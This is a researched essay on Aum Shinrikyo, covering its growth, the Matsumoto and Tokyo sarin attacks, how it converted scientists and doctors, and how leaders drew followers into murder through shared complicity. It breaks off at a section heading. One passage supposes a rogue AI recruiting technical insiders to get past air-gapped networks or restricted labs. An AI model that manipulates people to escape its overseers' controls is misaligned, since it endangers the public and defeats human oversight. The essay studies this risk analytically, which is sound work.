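# Aum Shinrikyo and the recruitment of scientists by violent groups

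## Aum Shinrikyo from yoga school to nerve-agent attack

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Sarin is a nerve agent, a poison that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles until the victim cannot breathe. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum was the first group outside a government to kill with chemical weapons. Members trained in medicine and science made the sarin on the orders of Asahara, who had failed to get into university.

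### From yoga to renunciation

Asahara grew up as Chizuo Matsumoto in a poor family in Kumamoto, southern Japan. Glaucoma had left him blind in one eye and with little sight in the other, and he went to a boarding school for the blind. He became an acupuncturist, moved to Tokyo in 1977, sold herbal remedies, and in 1982 paid a fine for breaking the law on medicines. By then he had joined Agonshu, a new Buddhist movement, and taken up yoga. He left Agonshu in 1984 and opened his own yoga school with about fifteen followers. The case study *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012; English edition *Aum Shinrikyo*) describes the group as peaceful at the start, giving its founder a living and helping its members towards enlightenment.

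Publicity drove much of the group's early growth. In 1985 *Twilight Zone*, a magazine about alternative religion, printed a photograph in which Asahara seemed to float cross-legged in the air. He soon announced that he was a holy warrior with a mission to save the world, and after a trip to India in 1986 he claimed enlightenment. That September he set up the first commune. Members who moved in, called *shukkesha* (renunciates), broke with family and friends and gave the group everything they owned. In July 1987 the school took the name Aum Shinrikyo and openly became a religion. Watanabe (2005), in *Aum Shinrikyō and Its Use of the Media*, cites a former member who estimated that a third of the disciples dropped out over the change.

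New recruits more than made up for them. Danzig and colleagues, who take their figures from the religion scholar Ian Reader, put membership at about 1,300 in July 1987, 2,300 a year later and 4,000 at the end of 1989. Renunciates, who gave up everything for Aum, numbered 3 at the end of 1986, 30 at the end of 1987, 117 at the end of 1988 and 390 at the end of 1989. Their number grew thirteenfold in the last two of those years, while total membership roughly tripled. Renunciates had no job or savings to go back to, and the scientists who later ran the weapons programs were among them. Asahara was still far short of the 30,000 renunciates he had said it would take to avert the end of the world.

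In April 1989 Aum asked Tokyo's government to register it as a religious corporation, which would bring tax advantages and legal protection from state interference. Parents whose under-age children had joined the communes protested, and officials rejected the application. Aum's members then confronted the officials, sent letters, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and in August the city relented and approved the application. By then senior members had already concealed a death during religious training and murdered a member who wanted to leave. In November they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and infant son, but nobody outside Aum could prove it until 1995.

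### The election of February 1990

Asahara formed the Truth Party and stood for parliament with 24 followers. They danced and sang outside railway stations in masks of his face. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. None of the 25 candidates won a seat. Many renunciates who had left the communes to campaign returned to ordinary life after seeing it again. In a sermon that March, Asahara blamed an international conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews.

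Aum's murders and Asahara's prophecies of destruction began before this humiliating election defeat. Watanabe points to the 1985 magazine interview, in which Asahara was already predicting a global nuclear war by 2006. In 1989 Asahara told a senior disciple to prepare for turning the religious organization into a military one, and he reasoned in advance that a loss at the polls would be a sign from heaven to go ahead with destruction. He was therefore not simply reacting to the defeat when it came. Still, the election probably sped up and widened something that was already under way. Danzig and colleagues give it weight. In their account, the defeat settled Asahara's view that ordinary people were not worth saving, and an order to obtain a biological weapon followed.

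In April 1990 Asahara summoned members to a seminar on the southern island of Ishigaki, where he said they would escape a coming disaster. Aum was itself trying to cause a disaster with a biological attack on the Tokyo area, which failed so completely that nobody noticed. By Watanabe's count, about 500 people at the seminar decided to renounce the world, bringing the total number of renunciants to 800. Over the next few years a small group of disciples kept working on biological agents, without killing anyone with them, and from 1993 they also worked on nerve agents.

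Aum's public standing recovered in the meantime. Asahara and his lieutenants came across as reasonable in a televised debate in September 1991, well-known intellectuals interviewed him, and student groups at Tokyo University, Kyoto University and elsewhere invited him to lecture.

### Members and money

The highest estimates of Aum's size come from *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a case study of Aum by the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Aum had claimed as many as 65,000 members worldwide, and most of the officials and experts the staff interviewed guessed 40,000 to 60,000. The Japanese government had not publicly corroborated any of these numbers. The totals do not contradict the much smaller figures for 1989, because 30,000 to 50,000 of the claimed members were in Russia, where Aum began preaching in earnest only in 1992.

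The membership figures are still uncertain. Three days after the subway attack, the Los Angeles Times' *Cult Attracted Many Followers--and Notoriety* (1995) reported the movement's own claim of 10,000 members in Japan and 30,000 in Russia. Watanabe gives the same figures a decade later, which suggests a repeated claim rather than a separate count. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says only that Aum may have had 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, with about 1,100 renunciates by 1995.

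Japanese citizens held all of Aum's highest posts, and an inner circle of a dozen or so senior disciples knew about the crimes and carried out most of them. The number of Russian followers therefore has little bearing on who made the weapons.

Money did not constrain Aum, which had assets of more than 100 billion yen, about $1 billion at the time, according to Japanese government estimates cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Much of it came from followers, who handed over anything from a telephone card to a house in Tokyo. Aum also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold its leader's bath water, and collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving.

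### Matsumoto and Tokyo

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. Their targets were judges who were about to rule in a lawsuit involving the group. The wind carried the gas into neighboring homes, and the judges survived. Police found weedkiller in the house of one of the victims and focused their investigation on him.

Danzig and colleagues count 8 dead and 200 injured at Matsumoto, while the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* lists 7 dead and about 500 injured. The eighth victim, a woman, died in 2008 after fourteen years in a coma, and many sources still give the original death toll. The difference in injuries is harder to explain, but the sources probably defined injury differently, as happened with the Tokyo figures.

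By March 1995 newspapers had linked Aum to sarin and the police were preparing to raid its buildings. Asahara learned of the plan and ordered an attack. On the morning of 20 March five members carried sarin onto subway trains that served Kasumigaseki, the district of government ministries and police headquarters. Danzig and colleagues think that Aum hoped for a catastrophe that would confirm Asahara's prophecies and let it seize power. The World Religions and Spirituality Project thinks it more likely that Asahara wanted to disrupt the police. If so, he failed, because the raids went ahead two days later.

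The death toll in Tokyo has risen over time. Prosecutors initially used figures of 11 dead and 3,796 injured. An older profile on the Federation of American Scientists site lists 12 dead, most later sources list 13, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. The later official figure of 6,252 injured mainly counts people who sought compensation, according to Danzig and colleagues, who estimate that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. Some of those still had trouble with memory and movement more than seven years later.

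Police arrested Asahara on 16 May 1995. *Impact and Ramifications* (Baffelli and Reader, 2012) reports that Japanese courts tried 189 people over Aum's crimes. Thirteen received death sentences, five received life terms, and one went free. Asahara blamed his disciples and largely refused to cooperate with the court, which sentenced him to death in 2004. The Supreme Court ended his appeals in September 2006, according to a news report reproduced by CESNUR, a center for the study of new religions. The same report attributes 27 deaths to his crimes. Japan executed Asahara and six followers on 6 July 2018 and the other six condemned followers on 26 July. Around 1,000 people stayed on in two successor groups, Aleph and Hikari no Wa, which have renounced violence.

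### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what is known about Aum's inner workings comes from people convicted of its crimes, and the largest part of that is their trial testimony. But the police wanted evidence for convictions in the sarin attacks and were much less interested in how the organization worked. Danzig and colleagues add that members did not cooperate fully in court.

Some members later wrote memoirs. Baffelli and Reader single out the books by Ikuo Hayashi (1998), a heart surgeon who took part in the subway attack, and Kiyohide Hayakawa (2005), one of Asahara's senior lieutenants. Both men say they sincerely believed at the time that they were carrying out acts of salvation. Both had since left the faith and repented, which may make them more honest, but a repentant killer also has a reason to attribute his actions to sincere belief rather than ambition. Japan Today's *Ex-Aum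 cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016) reports that Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, went further and called his former guru a "criminal". The novelist Haruki Murakami interviewed eight members and sixty victims, and wrote that he had made little attempt to check the accuracy of the members' accounts.

The Senate staff published their report within eight months of the attack, drawing on officials, former members and the Japanese press. They wrote that Aum had suffered no dramatic loss of members in Japan, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project describes a mass exodus of 80 to 90 percent, beginning in May 1995. The staff's report is valuable as an early record, but its numbers need checking against a second source wherever one exists.

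The best evidence on the weapons programs comes from interviews that Danzig and colleagues held between April 2008 and May 2012. Of the 25 interviews they list, 20 were with two men, Nakagawa and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya. The prison allowed an hour at most and no recording, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, refused to talk, so what is known about its failure depends heavily on his colleagues, some of whom were his rivals.

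The interviewees may also have misremembered events, which had happened fifteen or twenty years earlier. And each man could make himself seem less guilty by saying that he had only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues take this risk seriously but mostly believe the men, because the interviews came long after the convictions, the men often admitted responsibility, and their remarks about orders matched accounts from more independent sources. I think these are fair reasons to trust what the men said about who commanded whom, but weaker reasons to trust what they said about anyone's private beliefs.

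The researchers' first edition said that Aum's sarin factory had produced a small amount of sarin, but after more interviews they concluded in the second that it had produced none. They cannot interview the same witnesses again, because those witnesses have been executed. The film-maker Tatsuya Mori spoke with six of the condemned before they died. In *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, he recalls that Tomomitsu Niimi, whom the press portrayed as the most vicious of them, always bowed politely.

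### Converts and technical insiders

Conversion means adopting a group's beliefs and loyalties. Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause. In Aum, people often converted without radicalizing. Thousands converted, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations sharply distinguished the inner circle from the ordinary devotees, whom it described as innocent.

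A technical insider is someone whose skill or authorized access lets them do what an outsider cannot, such as a chemist who can make a dangerous compound or a clerk with the key to a records room. Such a person can help a violent group without adopting its beliefs, for instance for money or because someone has lied to them about the purpose of the work.

Violent groups want scientists partly for their tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when presenting his team's findings that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

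People who study the risks of AI ask about Aum because a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it, might try to persuade insiders to act for it. It might do this if it could not get past a technical defense, such as a computer network with no outside connection or a laboratory that only staff can enter. The danger depends partly on how hard it is to turn educated people against their professions and the public. Asahara turned doctors and scientists this way, and several of them later explained how. But he had years of close contact with them, much of it in closed communes, which an AI talking to a stranger through a screen would not have.

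## How Aum converted its scientists and doctors

Hideo Murai, Seiichi Endo, Tomomasa Nakagawa, Masami Tsuchiya, Ikuo Hayashi and Kenichi Hirose brought Aum much of the scientific and medical skill it later used for violence. Each had a career in science or medicine, or good prospects of one, when he met the group. All six had met it by the end of 1989, before Asahara ordered his first biological weapon, so they were not attracted by a weapons program.

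### Five careers given up

Murai studied physics at Osaka University, where he researched X-rays from objects in space. A classmate remembered a quiet man with good grades. He took a research job at Kobe Steel, lost interest in it after two years, and was fascinated by what he read in Aum's publications about yoga and psychic powers, according to Danzig and colleagues. He took his wife to Nepal for their honeymoon instead of Hawaii, the usual choice. When he returned in 1987, he resigned and became a renunciate at the age of 28. Asahara's first books had come out only the year before, so Murai probably became a renunciate within little more than a year of first reading Aum's publications.

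According to some profiles, Murai had a doctorate in astrophysics. Danzig and colleagues don't mention one, and he would have had little time to earn it between graduating in 1981 and leaving Kobe Steel in 1987, after at least two years there. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports only that he went to graduate school in physics.

Endo studied at Obihiro University of Agriculture and Veterinary Medicine, then did genetic research related to AIDS as a graduate student at Kyoto University's virus research center. Danzig and colleagues give his birth year as 1961, while other biographies say June 1960. He joined Aum in 1987 and broke off his training in 1988, when he renounced the world. His motives are the least clear of the six, partly because he refused to talk to the researchers.

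More is known about what Endo did for Aum after he joined. At Endo's suggestion, new followers drank Asahara's blood to absorb his spiritual power, and Aum charged thousands of dollars for the rite. Aum told them that a medical laboratory at Kyoto University, where Endo had studied, had found a special form of DNA in the blood. The lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto discovered that the university had never tested the blood.

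Nakagawa believed that he could enter altered states of consciousness without any training. This confused him, and he came to Aum wanting someone to explain it. He joined in February 1988, three months before he graduated from Kyoto Prefectural University of Medicine, and Asahara first noticed him because of his sensitivity to these states. He worked as a junior doctor for about a year, then gave that up on 31 August 1989, aged 26, to become a renunciate and Asahara's personal physician. About two months later he took part in the murder of Sakamoto and his family.

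Hayashi was much older and better established. According to a Japan Times report on his life sentence, he had worked at a hospital in Detroit and then headed a national hospital in Ibaraki, north-east of Tokyo. He began to look for something he thought modern medicine lacked, and found it in Buddhism. He first joined Agonshu, a movement Asahara had also once belonged to, and then joined Aum in 1989, at about 42.

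Hidetoshi Takahashi, a former member, thought that Hayashi turned to religion when he realized he was not saving his patients "at a fundamental level". The philosopher Masahiro Morioka (2025) quotes this remark in *How to Live in a Post-Religious Age*, first published in Japanese in 1996. It is only a fellow member's impression, but Hayashi's time in Agonshu supports it, because he was already looking to religion for what he missed in medicine before he met Asahara.

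Hirose was probably the most promising researcher of the six. He finished top of his year in applied physics at Waseda University in 1987, began a master's degree on high-temperature superconductors, and published a paper with his supervisor that July. Around the same time, he began to wonder whether what he was learning could help society. In 1988 he came across Asahara's books by chance and began corresponding with him. At Asahara's request, he turned down a job at the electronics company NEC and joined Aum in 1989, after finishing his degree.

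Hirose explained himself in "To Students," a manuscript he wrote in prison in 2008 while awaiting execution. A photojournalist had asked for it to use in talks warning students about cults. Hirose began by asking whether the reader had ever wondered about the meaning of life, by which he meant the purpose for which he was born. He wrote that Aum drew him in because it seemed to answer this question directly. He had given up his faith by the time he wrote the manuscript, so he had no reason to make Aum look good. But he was writing for undergraduates about a problem he expected them to have, and he may have given the search for meaning more weight than it had for him in 1988.

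### Masami Tsuchiya, 1989 to 1992

Tsuchiya's conversion is the best documented of the six, because Danzig and colleagues interviewed him eleven times, more than anyone else. He was a withdrawn child with few friends, and had strong feelings of déjà vu. He asked his teachers about these and thought their answers inadequate. He also had what he took for religious feelings, and started yoga to find a rational explanation for them. He considered going to the Himalayas to learn more about religion, but decided this was unrealistic and went to university instead.

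In the summer of 1986, in his third year, he and his girlfriend broke up. He injured himself and noticed that his emotional pain stopped, and after a while the physical pain did too. Again he looked for a rational explanation.

On 23 April 1989 a friend took him to an Aum dojo, a hall for training and meditation. While holding a yoga posture and looking at a photograph of Asahara, he felt himself leave his body. He had been puzzling over strange experiences since childhood, and the people at Aum took such experiences seriously and had an explanation for them.

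He took two years and four months from his first session to become a renunciate, compared with eighteen months for Nakagawa and roughly a year for Endo and Hirose. He earned a master's degree in chemistry at the University of Tsukuba and kept going to the university until June 1990. His parents found out in July 1991 and confined him at home. Late that summer he escaped to an Aum dojo, and on 5 September he became a renunciate. He spent the next year on religious training.

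Like Tsuchiya's parents, a former member whose own parents had got him out of Aum tried to stop Tsuchiya, and spent weeks trying to persuade him to quit. According to The Japan Times (2015), he has helped more than thirty people to leave and still regrets that he failed with Tsuchiya. His visits took place a few years before the subway attack, so they may well have been in the summer of 1991.

Tsuchiya was therefore already strongly committed to Aum before he entered communal life, having chosen it over his family and his degree. Being locked up may have hardened him, though. He had been drifting away from university, and now he had to choose at once between his parents and Aum.

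The Senate subcommittee's staff give a different reason. They repeat a Japan Times profile that said Tsuchiya "reportedly" joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. If this were true, the man who made Aum's sarin would have been closer to an ambitious chemist changing employers than to a convert.

The dates do not fit this account well. Tsuchiya stopped going to his university more than a year before he renounced the world, and then spent another year on religious training. Aum did not start work on nerve agents until 1993, so it is hard to see which chemistry laboratory would have tempted him in September 1991. The Senate staff were also not careful about his background. Elsewhere in the report, they list a chemical weapons expert from Tsukuba, presumably the same man, who had majored in "organic physics".

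Much of the religious account of why Tsuchiya joined comes from Tsuchiya himself, who had as much reason as any convicted member to stress his sincerity. But other people could have contradicted his dates, and the dates alone make it unlikely that he joined for the laboratory, though the laboratory could be part of why he stayed. Morioka, who had once planned to become a physicist, writes that he can understand the temptation to lose oneself in the technical possibilities of chemical weapons in such a closed environment.

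### How people met Aum

At least two of the six, Murai and Hirose, came to Aum through books and magazines, as did two other senior figures. Kiyohide Hayakawa, an engineer with a construction background, joined in 1986 after reading one of Asahara's books and set up the Osaka branch a year later. Fumihiro Joyu, later Aum's spokesman, was a keen reader of *Twilight Zone*, the magazine that had printed the levitation photograph. He attended an Aum seminar in the summer of 1986. The next year he took a job at Japan's space agency but left after a month to become a renunciate.

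The books attracted people outside science too. The former member who tried to talk Tsuchiya out of Aum had joined in the autumn of 1987 while studying Indian philosophy. By then he had read more than 2,000 books on religion, according to Fair Observer's *Cult Attraction* (2015), and the progressive ideas in a couple of Aum's books surprised him.

Asahara's books taught exercises as well as doctrine. The religion scholar Susumu Shimazono (1995), in *In the Wake of Aum*, traces much of their content to Agonshu, whose founder had published a training course for psychic powers in the 1970s. Asahara's 1986 book on psychic powers taught similar techniques. Its main goal was to awaken kundalini, an energy said to lie at the base of the spine. The book describes the energy as red-hot and gives its route, up the backbone to the top of the head. Anyone could try the exercises at home and see whether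 they felt it.

In *Initiation* (1987), Asahara also wrote that people who found the world full of pleasure were unsuited to his practice, because their lives had "not yet come to the dead end" that starts people on it. Contented scientists who read this would probably have lost interest. This is self-selection, where people already inclined towards a group seek it out, and it limits what we can learn from Aum's membership about its power to persuade anyone else.

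Aum began by offering yoga classes, and Shimazono writes that until 1986 it developed mainly around these and stories of miracles, such as healings. A class could give a newcomer a powerful physical experience on the first visit, as it did for Tsuchiya.

Asahara's campus lectures were another important means of recruitment. Danzig and colleagues write that many of those who joined came from universities where he had spoken. Takahashi, the former member who described Hayashi's motives, was a geology student when he went to one of these lectures. He asked Asahara whether science could help him with questions such as what a human being is, and Asahara told him that he was unlikely to find the answers in science. Takahashi had already "vaguely sensed this", so Asahara only had to confirm his doubt and offer an alternative.

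The Senate staff describe a much larger recruiting operation by 1995. Aum handed out leaflets, preached on street corners, taught yoga, meditation and herbal healing on campuses, and recruited through its computer shops, bookshops and noodle restaurants. It had a division for recruitment, the New Followers Agency. Early converts helped attract later ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Police Probe Focuses on Sect's In-House Corps of Elite Scientists*, published the week after the subway attack, describes a promotional video in which scientists from top universities, dressed in white Indian-style clothes, talked about reaching enlightenment with the help of high-tech treatments.

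None of the six is known to have joined Aum through a shop or a leaflet. The New Followers Agency probably did not recruit them either, since Aum seems to have set up its government-style ministries and agencies only around 1994. These channels may have mattered more for ordinary followers.

Drugs are a poor explanation for why these six joined. The Senate staff also found strong evidence that Aum used mind-altering drugs, sleep deprivation and isolation, and some of the experts they consulted thought that drugs helped it recruit. But Tsuchiya remembered making LSD for Aum between the autumn of 1994 and March 1995, years after all six had joined. Hirose decided to join through books and letters, and Tsuchiya had his first experience in an ordinary yoga posture.

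### Why it appealed to graduates

The wish to explain a mystical experience fits the cases of Nakagawa and Tsuchiya very well. Both had experiences that their education could not explain, and both went looking for someone who could explain them. Aum had a theory of such experiences and a method for producing more of them. When a student did an exercise and felt the sensation the teacher had predicted, someone with scientific training could take it as evidence. But Aum's converts came to believe much more than their experiences could support. Feeling heat in the spine shows only that the exercise can produce that feeling, not that Asahara had magical blood or knew when the world would end.

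In *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, Keiji Ueshima, an anthropologist of religion, says he thinks step-by-step physical training felt new to science graduates, who had got their knowledge from books. He also thinks clever people are more likely to notice the limits of reason, much as doctors see the limits of medicine. This sounds right for Hayashi, but most clever people who notice those limits do not join a group like Aum.

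More of the six were disappointed with science or their work. Murai was bored at Kobe Steel, Hirose doubted that his physics would help anyone, and Hayashi thought medicine was missing something. Morioka, who felt this disappointment himself, gives the fullest account of it. He was the same age as Murai and had also been drawn to astrophysics. He started a university science course in 1977, hoping physics would tell him why the universe exists and what happens after death. He found dull exercises and professors racing to publish first. When he told his classmates what was bothering him, they said such questions had no answers, so they chose not to think about them.

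Morioka concluded that a scientific career suits people who can ignore these "extraneous things." Those who cannot may drop out and lose their sense of who they are, and new religions are ready to recruit them. He left science after three years for the humanities, where he specialized in ethics.

But Morioka never joined Aum. He once picked up Asahara's book with the levitation photograph on its cover, felt an embarrassing excitement, and put it back. The man who later headed Aum's Nagoya branch bought the same book and became a member. Morioka puts the difference down partly to temperament, since he has never been able to believe that anyone has already found absolute truth, and partly to luck. The religious groups that approached him on campus could only tell him that their scriptures were true, and he thinks he might well have been interested if someone had offered him a mystical experience.

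If he is right, disappointment made people receptive to Aum but did not determine whether they joined. Disappointment is also very common, and many engineers, for example, are bored two years into their first job.

Aum criticized science but also appealed to it. Asahara told Takahashi that science could not answer his questions, yet Aum advertised a laboratory result about its leader's DNA and sold headgear that was supposed to synchronize the wearer's brain waves with Asahara's. Agonshu's founder had earlier written of "psychic powers provided by science" and techniques for changing genes. A graduate disappointed with science could join Aum and still hear familiar terms.

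Most of the evidence for the influence of science fiction concerns people other than the six. Joyu loved comics as a teenager and was fascinated by UFOs and psychic powers, and Hayakawa constantly read science fiction. Shimazono gives some weight to the view that Aum was a jumble of ideas from comic-book and left-wing culture, but he argues that Asahara's beliefs grew out of explicitly religious experiences. Comics were also far too popular in Japan for an interest in them to identify likely members. Morioka himself wanted to levitate and bend spoons, and his boyhood hero was the scientist in the film *Godzilla* who dies using his own superweapon to save humanity. Stories like this may have made it easier to believe that a small band of heroes would rescue the world, but liking them is a poor guide to who would join such a group.

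Some critics blamed Japan's elite education. Koa Tasaka, a chemist at International Christian University in Tokyo, told the Los Angeles Times that graduate schools produced people who cared only about chemical reactions and could not tell right from wrong. He wanted them to teach more common sense and ethics. Morioka found calls for better science education exasperating because he thought they missed what these students were looking for. Tasaka's theory might help explain what some scientists were later willing to do for Aum, but the known cases suggest almost the opposite reason for joining. Hirose worried that his research did no good, and Hayashi worried that he was failing his patients.

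In Ueshima's better version of the argument, Aum's system of promotion by merit worked perfectly on a generation that had grown up measuring its worth in test scores. Asahara did award ranks for progress in training. Murai and Joyu reached the highest rank open to a disciple, and Endo and Tsuchiya reached the one below. Promotion probably explains why people stayed and worked so hard better than it explains why they joined, since newcomers had no rank.

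Ueshima also points to the bankruptcies and corporate downsizing of the mid-1990s, but these came too late to explain why these men joined. Hirose had an offer from NEC when he joined. Hayakawa turned down a well-known Tokyo company that wanted to hire him around the time he was setting up the Osaka branch.

The wish to explain an experience is the best supported of these motives, although the clearest evidence for it comes from only two men. None of the motives was unique to Aum's scientists. Takahashi remembered members who wanted supernatural powers, admired Asahara's compassion, or had illnesses that had improved, as well as people with philosophical questions like his own. Several other new religions in Japan also had unusually young followers, but none of them attacked a city with nerve gas, so what attracted graduates to Aum does not explain how it later used them.

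### Did Aum look for scientists?

Scientists were a small minority of Aum's members, though it is hard to say how small. According to the Senate staff, Murai's Ministry of Science and Technology had over 300 members, "including a number of skilled scientists", so most of the 300 were presumably not scientists. Even if all of them had been, they would have been about 3 percent of the 10,000 members that Aum claimed in Japan.

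The communes may have had a higher share. Shimazono cites a list of 1,114 commune members that police found, nearly half of them in their twenties and three-quarters in their twenties or thirties. If everyone in the ministry was a renunciate, it included about a quarter of the people on that list, but it had to build weapons and equipment, which would have required many workers without degrees. Two former members told the Senate staff that Aum had specifically recruited working-class people for construction work. Some of Asahara's earliest and highest-ranking followers were office workers who felt stuck in clerical jobs, including Hisako Ishii, who officially became Aum's second-in-command.

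The press lists of brilliant graduates that circulated in 1995 are a poor basis for a count. The Senate staff's list gives Hayakawa a master's degree in architecture from Osaka University, but Danzig and colleagues write that he studied landscape planning at Osaka Prefecture University. The list gives Joyu a master's in artificial intelligence, while they give his field as telecommunications. These errors are minor, but they suggest nobody had checked the lists carefully. The lists also leave out everyone who read one of Asahara's books and did nothing. Without some idea of how many such people there were, we cannot tell from six converts whether scientists were easier or harder to convert than anyone else.

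Aum mostly found its scientists among its believers. According to Danzig and colleagues, it filled technical jobs by choosing the most suitable person from the followers it trusted. As a result, a virologist ran a program that worked with bacteria. Asahara first noticed the physician Nakagawa because of his trances, and Endo owed his high position largely to his religious and fundraising achievements. The researchers also note that, unlike many terrorist groups, Aum did not recruit people for violence.

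Hirose is a partial exception, because Asahara corresponded with him and personally asked him to give up his career. Asahara may have wanted a gifted physicist for the prestige, or he may have treated any keen reader the same way. Later, Aum clearly recruited people for their skills. The Senate staff confirmed that Aum recruited from the army, the police, and certain technology companies and university faculties. But it failed to hire experienced weapons makers when it approached Russian chemical-weapons engineers in the autumn of 1994.

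## How converts were brought to kill

Asahara was hurting followers for their own supposed good before any of them killed for him. Some schools of Buddhism, including Japanese Zen, allow a teacher to use force on a novice to clear away bad karma, the harm that past wrongs do to a person's future lives. In mid-1988 Asahara ordered his wife, Tomoko, to become a follower. She had no interest in religion and refused, so he hit her fifty times with a cane and shut her alone in a dark room for seven weeks. She gave in, and eventually reached the highest rank open to a disciple. According to Danzig and colleagues, she later approved of the treatment because she thought joining had been good for her and that she would never have joined without it.

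That autumn Asahara grew frustrated that too few disciples were reaching enlightenment, and beatings became part of the training, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. When he later called a murder a kindness to the victim, his senior disciples had already seen him justify beatings the same way.

### A death in training

In late September 1988 a follower named Teruyuki Majima died during training at Aum's headquarters near Mount Fuji. Danzig and colleagues describe an accidental drowning. According to a Japanese attorney's summary of the Aum cases, published by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA, 2009), Majima had begun to cry out and act strangely, and others in the hall drowned him by splashing water on him. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), thinks it misleading to call the death accidental. In his account,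 followers hung Majima upside down for a long time and then put him in very cold water, because he wanted to leave. Prosecutors never charged anyone with the death.

Asahara called together Hideo Murai, Kiyohide Hayakawa, Kazuaki Okazaki, his deputy Hisako Ishii and his wife. He told them that the movement was just gaining momentum and would lose it if Majima's death became public, then asked for their opinions. His wife suggested keeping quiet if they could make the death impossible to discover, and Ishii and Hayakawa agreed. Asahara also asked the followers who had been there when Majima died, and nobody objected. Asahara's own wish was obvious, but by asking the others he made the decision theirs as well.

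Murai, Hayakawa and Okazaki burned the body in the altar fire that Aum used for offerings of fruit and vegetables. Ishii and other senior women crushed the bones, and Hayakawa and Okazaki scattered the ashes in a lake. This was the leaders' first serious crime, and it gave everyone involved a secret to protect. Danzig and colleagues see it as a precedent for ignoring the law whenever the mission seemed to require it.

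A follower named Sanae Ouchi saw the body burning and was so shocked that she told her brother Toshihiro. Asahara was supposed to be able to read minds, so she then confessed to him that she had told her brother. Asahara called in Toshihiro, who admitted what he knew and promised to keep quiet. A few months later Asahara sent him to help with a murder.

### Shuji Taguchi and poa

Shuji Taguchi, a close friend of Majima's, had seen him die and knew about the cover-up. In February 1989 Taguchi decided to leave Aum. Asahara feared that Taguchi would go to the police, so he tied him up and locked him in a container. Asahara then summoned Murai, Okazaki, Hayakawa, Toshihiro Ouchi and Tomomitsu Niimi to discuss what to do, and sent them to find out whether Taguchi still meant to leave. When they reported that he did, Asahara told them to kill him, and they strangled him and burned his body. Lifton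 adds that Taguchi had admitted, under threatening interrogation, that he had thought of killing Asahara.

Four of the five killers had already helped to hide Majima's death or promised to keep it secret, so Taguchi was a danger to them as well as to Asahara. At his trial after the subway attack, Ouchi said that Asahara always used several people for a crime. He said that they watched one another, which made it hard to oppose what the group had apparently agreed on, and that each assumed somebody else would speak up if something were really wrong. As a defendant, Ouchi had an obvious reason to describe his guilt as shared, but his account fits the fact that Asahara had also consulted a whole group after Majima's death.

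On 7 April 1989 Asahara preached a sermon on poa. The word comes from a Tibetan practice that helps a dying person's consciousness leave the body, and Aum had used it for rituals meant to help the dead towards a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to killing. He said that if someone was building up so much bad karma that he faced hell, an enlightened person could kill him to save his soul. By this reasoning Taguchi's murder had helped him, because it stopped him from exposing Aum and suffering for it in later lives.

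Danzig and colleagues treat the sermon as a justification made after the killing. Lifton writes that Asahara had already used the word when he ordered the killing. If so, the killers had some religious reason from the start, and the sermon developed it. Either way, Asahara changed the doctrine when he wanted to silence a particular man, and he preached the new version in the same month that Aum applied to register as a religious corporation.

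Aum soon extended the doctrine far beyond Taguchi's case. It taught that everyone living in the material world was accumulating bad karma, so killing almost any outsider could count as an act of mercy.

### The Sakamoto murders

By the autumn of 1989 the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto had uncovered several frauds by Aum, and on 31 October he met its representatives to seek an agreement. Danzig and colleagues think he wanted Aum only to drop some dangerous practices and behave more like a traditional religion. The meeting went badly, and Sakamoto said he would make his findings public. Asahara told Murai, Hayakawa, Okazaki, Niimi, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa and his own bodyguard, Satoru Hashimoto, that they would have to "poa" Sakamoto.

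Some of the men may have been eager. Okazaki ranked just below Ishii, and Murai and Hayakawa were challenging him for his place. Danzig and colleagues cite a later account in which several planners saw the murder as a way to prove their loyalty and rise in the organization. In the World Religions and Spirituality Project's view, rivalry made senior disciples more willing to commit atrocities, and even to suggest victims, to please Asahara.

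They planned to ambush Sakamoto on his way home and have Nakagawa give him a lethal injection, so that the death would look natural. But 3 November was a public holiday, and Sakamoto was at home with his wife and one-year-old son. Early the next morning the men broke in and killed all three, because they thought they had to in order to avoid discovery. According to Lifton, Asahara's original order was apparently to kill only Sakamoto.

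Asahara was pleased when they reported back. He gave them a reason to be proud of the murders, telling them that they had done the family good and that its members would be reborn in a higher world. A few days later he called them in again, and a senior aide read aloud a passage of criminal law that prescribed the death penalty. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but the men could hardly have missed that the passage applied to them, which gave them a reason never to talk about the murders.

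Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that lesser crimes lowered the inner circle's inhibitions about worse ones, tied its members more closely to the group and made it hard for them to think of leaving. He worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so his view does not independently support that team's similar conclusion. But the list of killers fits his argument. Murai, Hayakawa and Okazaki had burned Majima's body and strangled Taguchi before they went to Sakamoto's home, and Niimi had also helped to kill Taguchi. Nakagawa and Hashimoto, who had done neither, were the two men Nakagawa remembered as badly distressed afterwards.

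He may have known less about how the other four felt. Asahara may also have kept choosing the same men because they had never objected. If so, the early crimes did more to show him who was willing than to make anyone willing.

### Nakagawa's month in a cell

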